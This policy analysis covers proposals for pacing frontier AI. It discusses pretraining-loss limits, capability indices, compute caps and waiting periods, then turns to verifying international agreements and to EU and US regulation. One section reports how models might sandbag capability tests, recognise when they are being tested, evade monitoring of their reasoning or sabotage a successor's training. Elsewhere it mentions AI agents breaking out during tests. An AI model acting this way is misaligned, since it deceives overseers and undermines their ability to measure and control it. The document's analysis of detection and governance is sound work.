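In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring a model directly instead of counting what went into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a score from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Testers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign. The result is the model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. In natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

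Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone is a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The measure has the advantage of working the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

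OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would need 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would need six or seven weeks, which would leave little time to negotiate a limit once models approach it. These rates are uncertain because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text for the test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

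Kaplan welcomed the proposal but had three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises. The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time its models learned to reason through hard problems in mathematics and programming, progress that the proposed measure would barely have reflected.

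Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make the score worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would catch this trick easily, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training data or objective for reasons that might be genuine.

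He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Comparisons between companies also need care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 150, the second company's score will be a third lower even if their models are equally good, because the same total uncertainty is spread over more tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this, for instance by averaging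 over characters instead of tokens.

Despite these faults, Larsen and colleagues would support the limit if a reasonable outside body judged compliance. They think companies could improve a flawed standard more easily than agree on a perfect one from the start. Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

### Capability indices

Governments could also limit what finished models can do. No single test works for long, because models soon get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI built on the method of Ho and colleagues, combines the results of many tests into one score.

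It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, explains that it places models and tests on the same scale, even if each model has taken only some of the tests. In its basic form, each model has an ability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

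expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should get half the questions right, one with 160 about 73%, and one with 170 about 88%. A computer program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. When a harder test comes out, results from a few models that have taken both it and the older tests are enough to place it on the scale.

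A speed limit could then cap how many points the best score gains per year. By September 2026 that score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain took about 4.3 months. If states halved the pace to seven points a year, the same gain would take about 8.6 months.

A year's allowance of seven points is about as wide as the confidence interval on some scores. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A government could not be sure whether a model had used none of the allowance or all of it. The baseline also matters. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, so a limit of half the earlier pace would be much stricter than half the current one.

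States would also need to use the same version of the index. Anthropic's version relies mostly on the company's private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to the notes titled *Epoch AI*. So Kaplan's figure of 149 for o3 can't be checked against a limit on the public scale. Private tests are still useful because companies can't train their models on the questions, but an independent body would have to hold them.

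The abilities that matter most for pacing may be the hardest to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that models' AI research skills were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### When models behave differently in tests

Companies have until now had a commercial reason to score as high as they can on capability tests, but a limit on capabilities would give them a reason to score low. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might train its models to underperform on tests of AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. A model might also do this by itself if it recognised the test and had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions.

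Auditors can try to expose hidden abilities by briefly training a copy of the model on the tasks being tested. If its score rises far more than that training could explain, the model was probably holding back. The AI Futures Project would also have AI systems search a company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to sandbag. It thinks these methods would probably work against a deceptive company. They might work less well against a deceptive model, since the records may contain no trace of a plan that no employee made.

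Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained as they get better at predicting text. He also expects the main ways of auditing their alignment to become less reliable. A poor test result would then be weak evidence that a model is below a limit, though a good result would still show that it is above the limit. Kaplan would therefore track how well a model can evade monitoring, along with its general capabilities and its effect on the speed of AI research.

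Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures. It is measured before the later training in which a model learns to act as an agent, so the model has less opportunity to plan a deception. This is a reason to record the loss even if states base their limit on something else.

### How much of the research AI does

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason people want a speed limit, so the most direct measure is the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

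The share of work done by AI is difficult to turn into a limit. Claude's 80% share of new code at Anthropic doesn't measure its share of the thinking behind that code. Even a perfect figure for all research work would be a poor measure of speed. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go five times as fast. At 95%, it would go 20 times as fast. Regulators could therefore miss a doubling of the pace if the figure were off by a few percentage points near the top of the range.

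Outsiders also depend on the company for the evidence. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company had a legitimate concern about helping other developers, but a foreign government could not have checked the conclusions without that evidence. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled how much AI was speeding up the work.

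The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would use such measurements as a trigger. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research, or to spreading existing AI more widely. Nothing would slow down before then, which should make the rule easier to accept for sceptics who think the threshold will never be reached.

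### Limiting the computing power for research

The AI Futures Project now favours a limit on the total computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the accounts would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
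3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as harmless.
4. An outside auditor checks the accounts.

In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on safety and other research. Another 4% runs filters against misuse, and 7% is idle. In a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay explosive growth in AI's intelligence by about a year.

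The cap has the advantage of limiting experiments as well as final training runs, so it would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. But a percentage cap allows more research compute whenever a company buys more chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company then acquired 4.3 times as much total computing power, it would have as much research compute as before. States that want a lasting limit would need to fix the number of chip-hours, or lower the percentage as companies add chips.

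Companies would also argue about what counts as capabilities research, because an experiment that makes a model more honest may make it more useful too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count too much rather than too little. They note that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but the company would then have no reason to spend more on safety. Their narrower definition provides that incentive but would lead to more disputes.

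Most other speed limits would need these accounts as well. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Waiting periods and Amodei's speed limit

The speed limit Amodei proposed in his November essay would limit time instead of compute. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. According to the passage Lifland quotes, the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

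Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, so the rule would have little effect while progress is slow and more if progress sped up. A company that finishes a better model every 60 days would be working one generation behind its newest model. If it began to finish one every week, it would be working eight or nine generations behind.

In Lifland's model, the two-month delay to fully automated AI research grows to between 3.5 and 5 months by the time AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. These median estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so a company might make many modest updates and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by adding up all the gains since the last model that completed a waiting period.

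The effect of a speed limit depends heavily on which use of a model it delays. If it delays only public release, the company can use the model internally from the first day, and the public will learn about the model's abilities later than it otherwise would. Amodei's limit applies to use in research, so a company could release a model to the public before its own researchers were allowed to build with it.

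His fifth principle would limit capabilities more directly, but he doesn't say at what levels it would apply. Anyone who set those levels would need tests whose results models can't manipulate.

### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project combined several of these measures into four options for the United States. It suggested introducing them roughly in order, but choosing only one of the second and third:

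1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could require them to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would be simple to enforce.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies would spend, for example, at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. A company that secretly used it to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.
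3. **A lag on research models.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. This is at least three times as long as Amodei's initial waiting period.
4. **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

Most of the extra time from the second option would come while models are still fairly weak. The third would slow progress more once models are more capable, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable, because better models could help with safety research.

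The fourth comes closest to limiting what people fear, and in August the group considered it the ideal. A company could move faster if it found a safer method, and would have to withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving. But the ceiling is alarmingly high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group admits this is enormous compared with aviation. It chose the ceiling as roughly what the United States could achieve without losing its lead over China, and assumed a 75% risk at full speed. Nobody can reliably measure such a risk, and assessors would face pressure from companies and politicians. By November the group was arguing that it was too early for this kind of pacing.

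Its members agreed that strict limits should begin once companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether strict limits should begin sooner, but all wanted trials of milder limits immediately.

An international agreement could use the same measures, but some of the details would change:

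- **Time.** The group estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so domestic pacing could gain a year at most. An international agreement might gain decades, enough to develop and correct more complicated rules.
- **Risk target.** A country that slows down alone has to guess how fast its rivals will move. An agreement that covers all the leading developers could aim for a much lower risk.
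- **Auditors.** Washington could appoint them for its own companies, but it would have to agree on them with Beijing, and each side would probably demand more access.
- **Secrecy.** Publishing all AI research would make cheating harder, but the United States would be reluctant to do this alone.
- **Emergency measures.** Without preparation, a pause that both sides trusted might require them to switch off most of their AI chips.

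International limits could also be more dangerous if they ended suddenly. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds up an overhang, a stock of unused means to move faster. Under a cap on pretraining, the overhang is better algorithms, and under a limit on research compute, it is chips that companies could quickly switch back to research. The longer an agreement lasted, the larger the overhang could become, and the faster AI might advance if a country left. The AI Futures Project's international plan therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement collapses.

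## How states could check that an agreement is kept

States can already count AI chips, photograph large data centres from space and protect employees who report a breach. They can't yet reliably check what a foreign data centre is computing without also seeing its owner's secrets. Most limits on frontier AI depend on that check, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four tasks, using a framework that they adapted from the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency:

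1. Confirm that the owner produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
2. Confirm that those models, and the data and code behind them, follow the rules.
3. Account for all the computing in known data centres.
4. Make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks the inspectors do worst, so doing three of them very well helps little if the inspectors neglect the fourth.

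Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, consider only computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months. 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The ban in the MIRI draft starts far below this, at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be harder to verify than the rules Baker and colleagues have in mind.

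### Declaring the chips

Each state would begin by declaring its AI data centres and the chips in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register of the chips' owners and locations, which inspectors would check by visiting the sites. If visits were too rare to catch someone moving chips between them, the sites could also have cameras and guarded perimeters.

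Inspectors also need a count of a state's chips that doesn't come from the state, and the chip factories can provide one. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. If their records show that 100,000 chips went to a country and inspectors find only 92,000 there, the government would have to account for the other 8,000. Belfield proposes giving every chip a unique identity, recording each change of owner, and conducting random audits.

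This needs laws and the cooperation of the chip companies, but no new science. It works much better for future chips than for those already sold. Nobody tracked the first owners of many existing chips, and smugglers have probably taken at least 100,000 H100s into China. The first register would therefore have gaps, which would shrink only as old chips wear out or become obsolete.

### Establishing what the chips do

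Once inspectors know where the chips are, Scher and colleagues would have them check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this.

The first relies on security features inside the chips. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software. Such features could make each chip record its activity for inspectors to analyse confidentially. This would give the clearest view of a chip's work and probably the smallest margin of error. Some of the features are already common because they protect against hackers. But each side would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip has a backdoor, and American officials might suspect China of altering the chips after buying them. Owners might also have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

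Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that both sides can examine before installation. They copy the data that chips exchange, and inspectors check whether it matches the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. Researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to tell from the copied data whether a cluster did only what its owner declared.

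The third method combines physical sensors with reruns of parts of the declared work. A company that declares a training run keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from various points in the run. Inspectors pick a segment of the run at random, repeat it on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare their result with the saved copy. They also calculate how much computing all the declared work should have taken, and use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much the chips actually did. If the two totals agree, the chips can have done little undeclared work.

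The calculation is hard to do precisely. Chips may add up the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so rerunning honestly declared work may not reproduce the original results exactly. Inspectors must also estimate how efficiently the chips could have worked. If the declared work accounts for 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum, but they could have reached 50%, a fifth of the achievable computing is unexplained. The owner may have used inefficient software or hidden some of the work. Baker and colleagues also list detecting falsified code and data as an unsolved problem.

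Belfield describes a simpler check that would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects secrets well but means the check can't distinguish one kind of work from another.

Cryptographers are also working on proofs of what a model has done. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify pacing. The prototype still has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). If that is the extra computing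 needed for each response, proving one response in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing needed to serve users. Such a sample might be practical, but it would show only which model answered, not what the provider's other chips were doing.

China and the United States would have to trust the same devices and proofs, so it matters who develops them. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers look for verification methods that both countries could help develop. They consider oversight, mathematical proofs and infrastructure, and find that some methods are more mature than others. They want more research and testing, involving officials and companies, before anyone settles on a practical arrangement.

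### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can check things that chip sensors don't measure, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because these arose much earlier in development. A model may also do its worst damage inside the company before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor.

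Anthropic was the first to give evaluators this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators. The company says evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine human control, or the alignment of their successors, during training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice.

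Altman had promised "employee-like" access, but the evaluators will get much less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved. None of the evaluators can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such evaluations yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

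These restrictions matter a great deal for verification because someone looking for work that a company has concealed needs to come across things it didn't choose to show. Informal conversations, such as those in the canteen, may be more useful for this than written reports. Someone checking a written safety case can work from the documents the company supplies.

Evaluators also have to convince people who weren't present for the evaluation. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything from its November report on automated research, and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers therefore know when evidence is missing, but they still can't examine it.

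The British parliament's business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's report, and a week later the company refused to give it the unredacted version. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, repeated the company's concern about helping competitors in her reply, but accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic is unlikely to show the Chinese government evidence that it withholds from legislators in a friendly country.

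### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Frontier development involves many people, any of whom might reveal a breach. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could each provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while the technical methods need years of further work or at least substantial progress.

A whistleblower programme would give employees a safe way to report certain violations to inspectors, and a reason to do so. It would work best when a secret project needs a large staff who have not all agreed to the deception. If only a few loyal people know, nobody may come forward. Employees in an authoritarian state would also risk far more than their jobs, so the agreement would have to protect them from their own government, which is very hard to guarantee even if the treaty requires it.

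Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Better lie detection might help, though governments could also use it against dissidents.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. A state may be able to start this work before an agreement exists. But an agency that finds a violation may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source, and other countries may then suspect that the accusation is political.

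### Looking for undeclared sites

To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, public information, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Each method can catch some of what the others miss. For example, a satellite can show a new building with large cooling equipment, and the electricity company may know how much power it uses.

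These signs are easiest to spot at very large sites. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the biggest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. Hiding a data centre of that size would be close to impossible. But 1,000 H100s, with their cooling, use only about 1.5 megawatts, which a large factory might also use. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so a government can learn less from satellites and electricity bills when the limit is low.

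*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore rates tracking chips from the factory as more effective than searching for undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. A state with a secret chip factory could avoid this tracking, but the factory would need ASML's chipmaking machines. *Mechanisms* judges that controls on such equipment could probably prevent secret production for years.

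### A data centre that trains in secret

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s and reports that all of them are answering users' questions, when 5,000 are actually training a new model. At the speed assumed earlier, those 5,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in 2.3 days and 10²⁶ in about 231 days.

| Method | Readiness | Would it notice? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site visits | Usable now, if states allow them | No | Every chip is where the state said it was |
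| Satellite images | Usable now | No | The site is declared and looks the same |
| The site's total power use | Usable now for rough estimates | Perhaps | User traffic rises and falls during the day, while training is steadier |
| Puzzles that reveal busy chips | Proposed | No | The chips should be busy anyway |
| Proofs of individual responses | Prototype | No | They cover the answers, not the other chips |
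| Repeated samples and power sensors | Need development | Yes, if the margin of error is small enough | The declared work explains only three quarters of the computing |
| Network taps | Need development | Yes | The chips exchange data that doesn't fit the declared work |
| Logs from inside the chips | Need development | Yes, if nobody has tampered with them | They record the training |
| Embedded evaluators | On trial at two American companies | Only with broad access | They might hear about the project or find its results |
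| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Perhaps | Someone involved has to talk |
| National intelligence | In use | Perhaps | An agency needs a source or an intercepted message |

A state could truthfully declare its chips and buildings but lie about the training it runs there. Of the methods available today, the chip register, site visits and satellite images would make the false declaration look true, because they check only the chips and buildings. Power readings, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might reveal the training, but no government could count on them. All the methods that should reliably detect it still need development.

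How often inspectors need to check the chips' work also depends on how long the training run takes. Monthly checks would give them several chances to catch this run if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, but with a limit of 10²⁴ the run would finish in less than a week, so they would need continuous monitoring.

Precision matters for the same reason. If sensors and repeated samples can account for the site's computing to within 5%, up to 1,000 chips' worth of work remains unexplained. Those chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, by which time other evidence would probably have emerged, but only 12 days to reach 10²⁴. An agreement with a high limit could therefore rely on fairly crude instruments, while a strict halt would need much better ones or an end to most large-scale AI computing.

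### Responding to a suspected breach

Inspectors who find a gap in the accounts would first look for an innocent explanation, such as a faulty sensor. The state would explain the gap and hand over more records, and the inspectors would repeat more samples or visit the site. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear inspections, and that an agreement could make refusal a breach in itself. A state would then gain little by refusing.

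False alarms could become a serious problem. If inspectors tested 500 data centres every week and each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, there would be about 26 a year. Each might look like cheating by a rival power. Governments would need a way to resolve these cases quietly, before politicians became involved, or they would soon stop trusting the instruments.

If a suspected violation is confirmed, someone has to decide on a penalty. The IAEA carries out inspections but leaves penalties to governments, referring apparent violations to them mainly through the UN Security Council. The same arrangement would keep AI inspectors from having to act as judges, but it would do little against the United States or China, because both can veto the Council's decisions.

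Some technical methods could enforce an agreement as well as verify it. A locked chip, for instance, could refuse to run anything that the inspectors hadn't approved. This would stop a violation immediately, without a vote. It would also give whoever held the keys power over another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. They warn more generally that verification without restraints could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

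### What arms control can teach

The nuclear regime is the usual model for AI verification. The IAEA checks each state's accounts of its nuclear material against the agency's own measurements, and AI inspectors would similarly check declared work against the computing that took place. The AI supply chain is easier to control in one respect, because it has fewer suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

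Nuclear inspectors have also faced a problem like the secret training run. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq worked on a nuclear weapon partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA regularly visited. Inspectors saw the material and buildings that Iraq had declared, but not the secret work nearby. States responded by writing an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives the agency wider access in the countries that accept it.

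The chemical weapons regime is a better guide to inspecting private industry. Since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have visited commercial plants as well as weapons stores. A company may cover equipment or switch off screens to protect its trade secrets, as long as it shows the inspectors in some other way that it is complying. AI companies could accept a similar arrangement.

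The chemical treaty also lets any member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. No government used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a public accusation is diplomatically risky and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. Routine checks are more likely to happen because they imply no suspicion, so an AI agreement should not depend on governments accusing one another.

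The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had neither kind of inspection. The Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

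Pasechnik's defection shows that one insider can expose a huge programme. But he defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, and states would need to detect violations of an AI agreement within weeks. Even detection within about a month, the IAEA's goal for the loss of weapons-grade material, would be too slow for a training run that takes 2.3 days.

AI differs from all three kinds of weapon because its most dangerous product is software. Inspectors can weigh plutonium or watch a technician destroy a shell, but the owner of a trained model can copy the file to another country before they arrive. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, while a computation leaves no such trace on the chips unless someone has arranged to record it. Verifiers therefore have to detect training as it happens or from records that nobody can alter afterwards.

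Dual use makes verification harder for AI than for nuclear energy. Most power stations run on uranium that is far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. They cannot tell by measuring an idle AI chip whether its owner will use it to translate documents or to train a forbidden model. Biology is a closer comparison, since the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons.

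Commercial secrets are the other obstacle. A nuclear inspector can weigh fuel without learning how to build a bomb, but an AI inspector has to check the models, data and code that companies most want to protect. Governments abandoned a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001 after the United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger American companies' secrets. Developers of network taps and cryptographic proofs will have to answer both objections by building tools that detect violations without revealing other information.

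## Why states with different approaches to regulation do not sign the same rules

Inspectors can only check a rule that states have accepted, and the main powers disagree about what that rule should be. The European Union regulates AI by law. The Trump administration relies mostly on voluntary measures, and China decides which AI services may reach its public but rejects outside supervision of its companies. India and many other developing countries want access to AI before they discuss restrictions. Almost all of these states' rules apply when a company releases a model and few apply during training, which matters a great deal for pacing development.

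### The European Union

The EU regulates AI much as it regulates machinery or toys. A company can sell its product anywhere in the single market if it follows common safety rules. Supporters argue that one law is simpler for companies than 27 national ones, and that people deserve the same protection wherever a model is developed.

Under the AI Act, a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these requirements. A developer has further duties if its model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the model is open. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and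 protect the model from theft. It does not need permission to train or release the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn from the market. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this request the first test of the Commission's new powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that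 it is assessing the companies' replies.

The EU may not have the power to punish the incidents in which AI agents broke out during tests, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run, which would help the Commission's case if the company later sold the model. If the sceptical lawyers are right, though, the Act hardly covers the stage of development that pacing would limit.

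The EU has also been softening its approach. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI inside products such as medical devices would have until August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready and that smaller companies needed simpler paperwork. It left the duties on frontier models in place, but a government trying to lighten its rules is unlikely to lead a push for much stricter ones. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, European governments responded that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

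### The United States

President Trump's AI policy is based on the belief that the United States is in a race it has to win. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directs agencies to remove rules that hold back AI, speed up permits for data centres and promote American technology abroad. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks and for research on controlling AI, so the administration accepts that the technology can be dangerous.

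The Trump administration rejects supervision by international bodies, which it accuses in its AI Action Plan of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. Kratsios repeated this objection at the UN in September 2025. That same week, Trump made the General Assembly a much narrower offer of an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

Trump argued against domestic regulation in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that 50 different sets of state rules are hardest on start-ups. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. It also asked for a "minimally burdensome"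 national standard that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

A president can't cancel a state law by himself, and the states have largely ignored the warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, while New York and California have passed laws on frontier models.

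Congress could settle the dispute but hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override some of these laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a different deal, which would override state laws but in exchange give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

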